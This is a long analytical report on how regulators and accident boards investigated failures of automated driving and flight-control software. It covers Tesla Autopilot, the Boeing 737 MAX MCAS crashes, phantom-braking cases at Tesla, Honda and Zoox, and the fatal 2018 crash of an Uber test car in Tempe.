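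The largest gap in the data is mileage. NHTSA acknowledged that missing data from Tesla's cars left the true crash rate on Autopilot uncertain. Comparing the number of crash reports across makers would not have been fair, because most other makers learn of crashes mainly through customers' claims. The agency thought this did not fully explain why Tesla's record looked different. Tesla has consistently said that Autopilot is safer per mile than the average human driver (Duffy, 2020). Testing that claim would require crash rates with and without Autopilot for similar cars and drivers on the same kinds of road.

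The case for a recall did not depend on whether Autopilot made Teslas more dangerous overall, which NHTSA could not show without mileage data and did not claim. Under the 1975 wheels ruling, the government needs to show enough failures, not that the product is worse than having no product at all. Even if Autopilot prevented more crashes than it caused, it could still have a correctable flaw that was killing people. The 467 crashes come to about one for every 4,350 recalled cars, a lower rate than the one broken wheel in 1,860 that the court thought was clearly enough. But the closer equivalent of a broken wheel is a driver who stops supervising without the car detecting it, and most such lapses presumably end without a collision.

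### How much responsibility the driver keeps

Huang's crash is the hardest case for the view that the design was at fault. He had told relatives that Autopilot had veered at the same spot several times before, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. He knew about the danger, but he was probably playing a game when he reached that spot.

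A defect finding does not excuse the driver. The Safety Act concerns what a maker must fix, and a driver can be badly at fault in a car that needs fixing. Juries divide the blame, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over another fatal Autopilot crash in Florida. Inattentive drivers also endanger other people, which strengthens the case for making Tesla act. In March 2023, a Model Y in North Carolina seriously injured a child who was getting off a school bus. Tesla's manual told the driver to pay attention, but that did not protect the child.

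Carmakers can foresee almost every kind of bad driving, so treating all foreseeable misuse as a defect would go too far. It also matters whether the maker had a practical way to prevent the harm. Tesla did, since its cars could already identify the type of road and other makers had found ways to let drivers share the steering without discouraging them as much. The Ford crash in Philadelphia is a more borderline case. The driver had been drinking, was probably using her phone, and was going about 27 mph over the speed limit in a work zone. The NTSB listed her impairment and distraction first in its probable cause, but it also faulted Ford for not integrating the car's speed-management system with BlueCruise well enough to stop her from speeding.

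## MCAS and the 737 MAX accident investigations

MCAS, flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, was working as specified when it pushed two airliners into fatal dives in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. NHTSA had closed its first Autopilot case after finding that the system worked as designed, but the MCAS investigators also asked why the specification had seemed safe. Regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed the specification.

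### Why Boeing added MCAS

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that US regulators first certified in 1967. To save fuel, Boeing gave it engines with larger fans in redesigned housings. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a set of recommendations from September 2019, explains that these engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack. The control column could then have felt lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, which certification rules do not allow.

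Boeing altered the aerodynamics and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which trimmed the nose down in these conditions. MCAS also spared airlines the cost of simulator training. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on the first crash, the MAX had to handle enough like the previous 737 for pilots to switch to it without that training.

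### How an activation ran

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail whose angle affects whether the nose tends to rise or fall. Pilots also move it with electric switches on the control wheel, a process called trimming, so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the column.

The software ran on one of the aircraft's two flight control computers, which took turns from flight to flight. Each computer used only the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side. In the original version, an activation went like this:

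1. MCAS became active if a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the sensor's reading passed a threshold that depended on speed.
2. It moved the stabiliser nose-down by about 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees, so a full activation took a little over nine seconds.
3. If the reading then fell far enough, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. If the pilot used the trim switches, MCAS stopped and reset. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS started again.

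With a working sensor, the reading would fall as the nose dropped and the cycle would end, but if the sensor was stuck on a high value, each correction by the pilot led to another activation. Boeing assumed that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral each time. If they fell short, the next activation started with the stabiliser already partly nose-down. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two full activations with little correction between them could take it to the limit.

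On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted any nose-down trim. Boeing also disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to trim the nose down while the pilot was pulling back. The crew could still disconnect the electric trim motor with a pair of cutout switches, but would then have to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

### A stronger system with the same hazard rating

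Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres and limited its movement of the stabiliser to 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft needed more help near a stall at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. KNKT found that Boeing had briefed the FAA's flight test staff and updated one description of the system, but had not updated the stabiliser's safety assessment. The FAA's flight control specialists may therefore not have known about the change.

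The safeguards a system needs depend on how bad its failure would be. Boeing used four levels (minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic) and rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. A major failure can happen as often as once in 100,000 flight hours, while a hazardous one must be rarer than once in 10 million, which generally means using two sensors. Because of the lower rating, Boeing also did not have to do formal failure analyses that, in KNKT's view, could have exposed the reliance on a single sensor.

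The rating depended on Boeing's assumption, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would notice the unexpected trim, respond within three seconds, hold the nose up with the column and then use trim to relieve the force on the column. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to correct each one in turn.

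KNKT and the NTSB give different accounts of how Boeing tested an unintended MCAS activation. According to KNKT, Boeing simulated one only up to the old limit of 0.6 degrees. The NTSB notes that pilots reassessed the hazard in a motion simulator after the limit changed, and that Boeing kept the rating. More importantly, both found that Boeing had simulated the stabiliser's movement without the sensor failure that would cause it. In a real failure, the same bad sensor would also set off a stall warning and produce false speed and altitude readings.

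KNKT also argued that the sensors failed too often for a hazardous rating. It counted one failure in about a million sensor-hours on the MAX, ten times the permitted rate, but one failure is very little evidence for a rate. Boeing's figures for the whole 737 fleet show 25 stall warnings around take-off in more than 240 million flight hours, mostly because of these sensors. That is about one in 10 million, close to the permitted rate. The case against the design is stronger if it rests on the consequences of a failure, since one failure could both activate MCAS and make it harder for the crew to understand what was happening.

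### Lion Air Flight 610

In late October 2018, speed and altitude faults kept recurring on a new Lion Air MAX. On October 28, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor with a refurbished one that read 21 degrees too high. Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair shop, had most likely miscalibrated it. Boeing's tests later showed that the standard installation check would have caught the error, but the engineer had not recorded the readings, and KNKT could not confirm that the check was done properly. The FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate the day the Indonesian findings came out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

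On the aircraft's next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS activated repeatedly. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, pointed out that the aircraft was diving. After 12 activations and about three minutes and 40 seconds, the captain used the cutout switches. He continued the flight, trimming with the hand wheel, although the stall warning never stopped. In the maintenance log he reported disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light, but not the stall warning or the runaway trim. Mechanics in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure system, which had not caused the faults, and released the aircraft.

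Flight 610 took off at about 6:20 the next morning with 189 people on board. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the nose lifted. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They later extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, then retracted them again. MCAS activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes.

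The captain kept control by trimming the nose back up after each activation. He did not tell the first officer how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer was working through a checklist for unreliable airspeed, parts of which only made sense if the aircraft was stable. At 6:30:48, the captain asked him to take over. The flight data recorder shows what happened next, with lower trim values meaning more nose-down:

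| Start of activation | MCAS trimmed down | Trim reached | First officer then trimmed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 units | 1 second |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 5 seconds |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 2 seconds |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 2 seconds |

The trim was at 5.4 units before the first of these activations. By the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, above the regulatory limit of 75 pounds for a short effort. MCAS activated once more at 6:31:53, and the recording stopped a second later.

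One piece of software on the aircraft did not meet its specification. The MAX should have displayed an alert when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a programming error restricted the alert to aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing knew about the error but had judged that the missing alert did not affect safety, and it planned to restore the alert in the next display software update. KNKT thought the alert would have led mechanics to check the sensors after the earlier flight.

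### Why the fleet kept flying

On November 7, 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive describing the effects of a bad sensor and telling pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. Boeing began work on a software update while airlines kept flying the MAX.

An FAA analysis from December 2018, which became public at a House of Representatives hearing a year later, predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed the software. That would be an unacceptable record for an airliner, but the FAA expected the fix within months and thought that pilots who knew about the directive would usually cope until then.

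The forecast helps to explain why waiting seemed tolerable. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would come to about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The few hundred aircraft in service flew roughly 100 aircraft-years between the first crash and the second, so the forecast implied about a 1% chance of another crash in that period. The FAA had more likely overestimated how well crews would cope, though the second crash could have been bad luck. The JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an international review of how the FAA had certified the aircraft, later recommended that the agency reconsider how it analyses risk and takes interim action after a fatal crash.

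### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

On March 10, 2019, shortly after Flight 302 left Addis Ababa, its left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees higher than the right one. The stick shaker started, and the captain's speed and altitude displays showed false low values. The NTSB summarised the rest from the preliminary accident report:

- After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain corrected only part of this.
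- Five seconds after he released the switches, MCAS activated again. He fully reversed this second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim because of the first.
- The pilots discussed the cutout switches and used them. MCAS could no longer move the stabiliser, but they had to keep pulling to hold the nose up.
- About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two very brief nose-up inputs from the electric switches. This means that the pilots had probably turned the electric trim back on.
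- Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

Before turning the trim back on, the first officer had tried the hand wheel and reported that it was not working. The engines were still at take-off power, and the wheel becomes harder to turn as speed increases. All 157 people on board died.

China and Indonesia grounded the MAX the next day. Britain, Australia and the European Union followed on March 12, while the FAA still said it had no basis to do so. The FAA grounded the aircraft on March 13, hours after Canada did. It cited satellite tracking data and evidence from the wreckage that linked the two crashes.

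### What pilots could reasonably do

The flight recorders let investigators test Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. On Flight 610, the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, much as Boeing had expected, but he did not start trimming until MCAS had run for ten seconds. At the next activation, he started trimming after eight seconds. KNKT reasoned that pilots were reacting to how heavy the column felt, since they did not know MCAS existed. Boeing had proposed leaving MCAS out of the flight crew manual, and the FAA had agreed, because the system ran automatically and Boeing did not expect crews to encounter it in normal operation.

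KNKT listed nine contributing factors without ranking them. They include MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, the missing guidance and Boeing's incorrect assumptions about pilots, as well as the sensor's repair and installation, the incomplete maintenance log and the crew's handling of the emergency. KNKT also noted that Boeing's assumptions had been consistent with industry guidelines and that MCAS had met the certification requirements on that basis.

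The problem extended beyond one aircraft, so the NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing and other makers of US-certified airliners review every safety assessment that relied on pilots responding immediately and correctly. It wanted the reviews to consider all the alerts that a failure might set off. It also called for better methods of predicting how crews would react, and for cockpit systems that identify the most urgent action. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that investigators had found a gap between the assumptions and the accident crews' "real-world experiences".

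The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight survived the failure, but this does little to support Boeing's hazard rating. They had a third pilot watching, and the captain had discussed the aircraft's recent faults with an engineer, yet they still needed nearly four minutes to find the right response.

### Delegated certification

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, it appoints employees of the manufacturer to approve some of the work on its behalf, and an FAA office supervises them. Boeing had worked under this arrangement since 2009.

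The FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, led the panel, which included experts from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities. The JATR found that Boeing had never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Its description was spread across many documents, some of which Boeing had not updated as the design changed. The panel also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently judge Boeing's plans for certifying it.

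The panel did not fault delegation itself, because most aviation authorities delegate and the practice can be safe with proper supervision. But the FAA office responsible for Boeing had too few experienced engineers, and there were signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees acting for the regulator. The FAA group that set pilot training was also not fully aware of how MCAS worked, a failure that later led to a criminal charge against Boeing.

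The rules for modified aircraft made it easier to miss the danger. Boeing certified the MAX as a new version of the 737, so it had to reassess only the parts it had changed and those the changes affected. The JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, but that the process did not adequately address how changes interacted with each other and with the crew. It recommended assessing every change in the context of the whole aircraft, and warned that complying with every rule does not guarantee safety in situations the rules do not cover.

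The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure put more of the blame on Boeing's management. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the committee's main themes. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) calls the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so its language is more political than an accident board's, but its criticism of the oversight agrees with the international panel's findings.

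### The dispute over Flight 302

Ethiopia's accident investigators published their final report in December 2022. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces the report's probable cause, which was that MCAS repeatedly commanded the nose down because of a false sensor reading. The US and French accident boards, which took part in the investigation, agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report left out too much.

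The first disagreement was about why the sensor failed. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor's external vane and broken it off. It said it had given the Ethiopian investigators evidence for this that did not appear in their report. The Ethiopians said they had found no evidence of a bird strike, according to WTOP's *US officials criticize Ethiopian report on Boeing MAX crash* (2022). The cause matters for assessing the sensor's reliability, but less for assessing MCAS because, as with Qantas Flight 72, the weakness in the software did not depend on why the sensor reading was false.

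Investigators disagreed more about the crew's actions. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* reports that the NTSB believed the pilots' poor management of the emergency and the airline's inadequate preparation had also contributed to the crash. The French board, the BEA, also wanted more attention paid to the crew's performance. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, both boards complained that the Ethiopian report had ignored or suppressed information from the flight recorders. The NTSB also said it was misleading to claim that crews lacked documentation on MCAS, because Boeing had sent information to every MAX operator four months before the crash.

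The critics were right that the report should have examined the crew more closely. The pilots left the engines at take-off power, and they probably turned the electric trim back on against the FAA's instructions. John Lauber, a former NTSB member, argued in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that leaving out such factors meant missing safety lessons. But the pilots had also followed the directive's main step, switching off the electric trim, which left them struggling to hold the aircraft level. The directive did say they could use the electric trim to relieve the force before switching it off. Still, a procedure that depends on pilots doing this in the right order while a stall warning shakes the column is a weak substitute for a second sensor.

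### The redesign and the 2020 reform

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after a grounding that Flightradar24 puts at 20 months. Boeing had changed MCAS in three main ways:

- It compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
- It can never move the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot keep control by pulling on the column.

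Any one of these changes would probably have prevented both crashes. The first required no new sensors, since every MAX already had two. Boeing also made the disagreement alert work on all aircraft, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the MAX.

Congress changed the certification process in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must itself check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates work on a new critical feature. The Act also gives the agency a say in which company employees can act on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with those employees. It keeps the system of delegation, in line with the JATR's advice.

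### Why the inquiries reached the software

Investigators identified MCAS quickly because the flight recorders logged automatic trim separately from the pilots' inputs. They could see which had moved the stabiliser without having to infer it from damage or memory. NASA's engineers had no such record for most of the Toyota crashes they were trying to explain. MCAS also followed a short written rule, so investigators could predict what it would do with a given sensor reading.

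The FAA knew about MCAS within days of the first crash but chose to change procedure rather than ground the aircraft, partly because miscalibration, poor maintenance and crew errors had all contributed to the crash. The second crash involved another airline, another crew and a sensor with a different fault, but the same repeated nose-down trim. The design was now the obvious common factor, and it was hard to argue that informing pilots better would be enough.

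Authorities in other countries could also act without waiting for the FAA, which had certified the design. Indonesia and Ethiopia led the accident investigations because the crashes happened there. Foreign regulators could ban the MAX from their own airspace, and by March 13 the FAA was almost alone in allowing it to fly. No foreign authority put comparable pressure on NHTSA over Autopilot.

MCAS worked as specified, so investigators could not blame a coding error and had to examine the reasoning behind the specification. Certification had required Boeing to write down much of that reasoning. In its safety assessment, Boeing stated what pilots would do and how serious a failure would be, and investigators could compare those statements with the flight recordings second by second. NHTSA had no such document for Autopilot and had to ask Tesla about its assumptions after Joshua Brown's death.

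## Phantom braking and the closing of cases for low harm

Boeing had to predict how serious an MCAS failure would be before the 737 MAX carried any passengers, and it got this wrong. NHTSA usually judges severity later, from what has happened on the road. It did so in PE22-002, its investigation of phantom braking in Teslas. Phantom braking is when an automated system brakes suddenly with nothing in the way. NHTSA had about 25,900 reports but no crashes, so it closed the case on June 29, 2026, without any action by Tesla.

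### Four years of reports

ODI opened the preliminary evaluation on February 16, 2022. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), owners of 2021 and 2022 Model 3s and Model Ys had sent NHTSA 354 complaints in nine months, and the case covered an estimated 416,000 cars. When NHTSA closed the case with *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), those figures had grown to 1,182 complaints and 695,000 cars. Tesla had another 25,731 reports, and removing duplicates left a combined total of about 25,900. ODI counted 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers. If that count covers all the reports, about one car in 200 was affected, and those cars averaged about seven reports each.

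The case concerned braking while cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on. It did not cover automatic emergency braking, which is always active and sounds a warning when it intervenes. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop or leave their lanes.

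That range includes both mild and very hard braking. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is about 0.15 g, while losing 20 mph in one second is about 0.9 g, close to the hardest stop most cars can make on a dry road. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) asked Tesla for the peak and average deceleration in 148 clips of confirmed false slowdowns. Those figures would show which kind of braking was more common, but NHTSA left them out of its closing document.

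### Shadows and the loss of radar

NHTSA did not identify a root cause but reported two clues. Many owners described sunny weather with shadows on the road, and Tesla's data partly matched the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

Radar measures distance and closing speed directly from reflected radio waves, while a camera system has to estimate them from images and can mistake a dark shadow across the lane for an obstacle. Without radar, the car had no second type of sensor to indicate that the road was clear. This is the most likely explanation for the phantom braking, but the evidence is circumstantial.

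Radar does not eliminate the problem. Honda's emergency braking, which uses both radar and cameras according to CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported*, has drawn many complaints of false braking. Metal structures can produce strong radar echoes. NHTSA asked Honda in *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024) whether incidents had happened near features such as overpasses and construction plates.

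### Choosing when to brake

Whatever its sensors, a braking system needs a rule for how certain it must be before it acts. Suppose the software gives each scene a score from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of an obstacle, and brakes when the score exceeds a threshold. In this invented example, a fleet encounters one million harmless shadows and 100 real obstacles:

| Threshold | Shadows that trigger braking | Real obstacles missed |
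|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5,000 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 500 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 15 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 removes nearly all the phantom braking, but the cars miss 15 obstacles instead of one. At 0.6, the software brakes for only one shadow in 2,000, but shadows are so common that it still brakes for them about five times as often as for real obstacles. To reduce both kinds of error at once, engineers have to improve the sensors or the software that interprets their data.

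Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic curve, and NHTSA asked Honda for its curve, false-positive rate and braking thresholds. *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives* (Boigon, 2024) reports carmakers' objections to a new federal rule. Carmakers have an interest in a weaker standard, but they are right that demanding more braking will produce more false alarms unless detection also improves. Some phantom braking is therefore reasonable in a system that stops for real obstacles, and a regulator has to decide how much to allow.

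### Why NHTSA closed the case

NHTSA had one report for every 27 cars, a far higher rate than in the 1975 wheels case. The reports were unverified, but their number was far more than trivial. The harder part of the legal test was showing an unreasonable risk to safety.

NHTSA found "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". The braking had not moved cars sideways in their lanes or closed the gap to the vehicle behind enough to cause a collision. This fits ODI's published risk matrix, in which a fault that causes only minor injuries never reaches the red zone, however common it is.

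A rough calculation supports the agency's view of the typical case. A driver following one second behind a Tesla at 70 mph is about 103 feet back. If the Tesla loses 15 mph over two seconds, the gap shrinks by 22 feet in that time and by 22 feet each second afterwards. The following driver has nearly six seconds to respond, and a driver half a second behind has just over three. That is enough for most drivers, but perhaps not for one who is distracted or driving a heavy truck. The harshest braking in NHTSA's range would leave less time.

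The lack of crashes is strong evidence of low harm because there were so many reports. NHTSA may have missed some collisions, since a driver who hits a Tesla from behind would normally get the blame and might not know why it braked. But the Tesla's owner would have had good reason to complain, and the Standing General Order required Tesla to report serious crashes involving these systems. NHTSA is therefore unlikely to have missed many serious crashes.

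The court decisions of the 1970s would also have made it hard for NHTSA to force a recall. Because a Tesla driver could stop the braking by pressing the accelerator, NHTSA would have needed to forecast more than a negligible number of crashes, and it had no recorded crashes to extrapolate from.

### Why the complaints fell

NHTSA also cited a steep decline in reported incidents, to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. It noted that Tesla had released updates in February and March 2022 to address unexpected slowing, but did not directly credit them with the decline.

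The updates may have helped, but the published figures do not show how much. Both updates came within weeks of the investigation's opening, and ODI received more than 800 of its 1,182 complaints after that opening, though some of those may describe braking from before the updates. Monthly counts by software version would show whether incidents fell as soon as owners installed the updates, but NHTSA did not publish any.

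Publicity probably explains part of the peak in complaints. NHTSA found that complaints coincided with a Tesla recall for false emergency braking, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. Some owners presumably reported braking they would otherwise have tolerated. NASA's engineers suspected that publicity had a similar effect on complaints about Toyota. But Autopilot was still in the news in 2024, after the recall of two million cars, so fading publicity is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

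Owners may also have become used to the braking, or stopped using cruise control. The case covered only 2021 and 2022 models, so the decline does not show whether newer Teslas had the same problem. NHTSA had asked for data on 2023 and 2024 cars as a comparison, but its closing document does not include that comparison.

Tesla might also have made the cars less likely to brake. That would reduce complaints but cause more missed obstacles, and those misses would be more likely to appear in a different investigation, such as NHTSA's inquiry into crashes in poor visibility. The best measure of improvement would be the rate of false slowdowns per mile together with the rate of missed obstacles.

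The cars probably improved, since incidents fell so far and stayed low for more than two years. But the case for closing the investigation does not depend much on why incidents fell, because NHTSA had found no crashes even when complaints were at their peak.

### Smart Summon's minor crashes

Nearly three months earlier, NHTSA had closed PE24-033, an investigation that did involve crashes. It concerned Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner move a car across a car park using a phone app. When ODI opened the investigation in January 2025, it was concerned that users might not have enough time to react, according to NHTSA's *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025).

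The case covered about 2.6 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) lists 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes. The cars mostly hit parking gates, short bollards and parked vehicles, often early in a session, when the app did not give the user a full view of the surroundings. In two crashes, snow partly or fully covered the front cameras and the software did not detect the blockage. Tesla sent out six updates during 2025, four to help cars detect blocked cameras and two to help them recognise gates and other objects.

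No crash injured anyone, set off an airbag or left a car needing a tow. NHTSA closed the case on April 3, 2026, citing "low incident occurrence and low incident severity". It said incidents occurred in a fraction of 1% of millions of sessions. That is a very loose description, since 159 incidents in even two million sessions would be fewer than one in 12,000. The true rate is probably higher than the reported rate, because many owners would not report a scraped bumper.

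The low speeds alone do not make the feature safe, because a slow-moving car can seriously injure a small child. NHTSA's severity finding relied on the fact that none of the reported incidents involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user.

### When false braking led to a recall

Tesla recalled cars for false braking in October 2021, though it knew of no crashes. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes a fault in a software version Tesla sent to testers of Full Self-Driving late on October 23. Reports of false collision warnings and emergency braking began the next morning, and by that evening Tesla's engineers could reproduce the problem reliably.

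The fault began when a car came out of a mode in which one of its two computer chips was in sleep mode. The chips did not communicate properly, so the neural networks that processed video on one of them ran irregularly. The system could then calculate a negative velocity for nearby vehicles, as if they were moving towards the car, and trigger the brakes. Tesla switched off emergency braking on some of the affected cars, which stopped the false alarms but removed the protection. It began sending out corrected software on October 25 and decided the next day to recall all 11,704 cars.

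The main difference from PE22-002 was that Tesla had found the cause. Under NHTSA's 2016 bulletin, investigators who know the root cause of a software hazard do not have to wait for it to hurt someone. Emergency braking can also be much harsher than the usual slowdown under cruise control. In PE22-002, NHTSA had no identified fault, so the lack of crashes mattered more.

Other makers have recalled vehicles for similar problems. GM recalled 55,755 pickup trucks because a camera module could falsely detect an obstacle, according to *Emergency braking can activate unexpectedly* (2024). Justia's *MAZDA CX-90 2024* (2024) records a recall of 9,914 Mazdas for false detections.

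Zoox's robotaxis could brake hard when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk, as NHTSA (2025) explained when it acknowledged the company's recall. NHTSA linked the system to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles, far fewer than the number of phantom braking reports about Teslas.

### Honda's unresolved case

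NHTSA began investigating Honda's emergency braking five days after it opened the Tesla case. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) lists 278 complaints about Accords and CR-Vs, fewer than Tesla had, but six alleged crashes. By the time NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in April 2024, the combined records from owners and Honda included 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. Since injury incidents outnumbered crashes, the braking itself had apparently hurt some people. The investigation now covered about three million cars.

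Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limitations. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. Both accounts could be true, because a system can brake unnecessarily while working as designed. Outsiders cannot easily judge how often this happened, because American Honda submitted its detailed incident data to NHTSA as confidential.

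In a separate class action, a jury found for Honda in April 2026, though the verdict does not bind NHTSA. According to the Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord*, the company argued that no system can be perfect and that imperfections do not make a system legally defective. That argument is sound, but it does not show that Honda chose a reasonable balance between false braking and missed obstacles.

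On July 24, 2026, Honda announced a software update for the models and years at issue in the lawsuit. American Honda's *Product Update* (2026) told dealers that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration. A week later, a second version of the *Product Update* (2026) removed that explanation and described the update as a way to "enhance driver experience" by changing when and how much the cars slow down. Honda did not explain the new wording. The difference matters because a maker that knows of a software fault posing an unreasonable risk must recall the cars, but it can offer improvements voluntarily.

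Honda's update is not a recall, and it does not cover the 2020–22 CR-Vs and 2021–22 Accords that NHTSA is also investigating. The engineering analysis still appears to be open, more than four years after the first Honda case began.

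## Investigating driving behaviour learned from data

NHTSA could close the phantom braking case without knowing why the cars braked, because it had found no crashes. When a car fails to recognise something and a person dies, investigators need a fuller explanation, but there may be no faulty line of code to find. The NTSB explained much of one such failure after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. NHTSA now has two investigations, each covering millions of cars, into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) has defects of this kind.

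### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to develop an automated driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An Uber employee, known as the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did. The car scanned the road with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted where it would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and treated an "other" object as stationary. Its predictions also used the object's past positions, but it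 discarded these whenever the classification changed.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
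| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors had detected the woman more than four seconds before the software predicted a collision. Her past positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified her.

Uber had also restricted emergency braking. The software could brake at no more than about 0.7 g and could increase the braking only gradually. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the allowed braking could not prevent the crash after the pause, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. In Tempe, the alert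 came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

The pause probably made less difference than the bad predictions. I roughly calculate that if the car had started braking within Uber's limits 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit at 30 to 35 mph. If it had started four seconds earlier than that, it would have had enough time to stop.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Prosecutors later charged her but not the company.

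### What Uber's data could explain

Uber gave investigators the software's log and a playback of the sensor data. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists Uber's chief of staff for the project and a Volvo director as members of the group that examined the automation. The NTSB checked the log's record of the car's movements against Volvo's recording modules, and the two matched, but it had to rely on Uber's log for the classifications.

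Investigators could use the log to explain how unstable classifications led to a wrong prediction, because programmers had written the rules that connected them. The log was less useful for explaining the classifications themselves, which in systems like this usually come from trained networks. The NTSB said the software never identified her as a pedestrian because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. That may explain why the label "pedestrian" never appeared, but not why the software kept switching between the other labels. To find out, investigators would probably have had to study the training data and test the classifier on many similar scenes.

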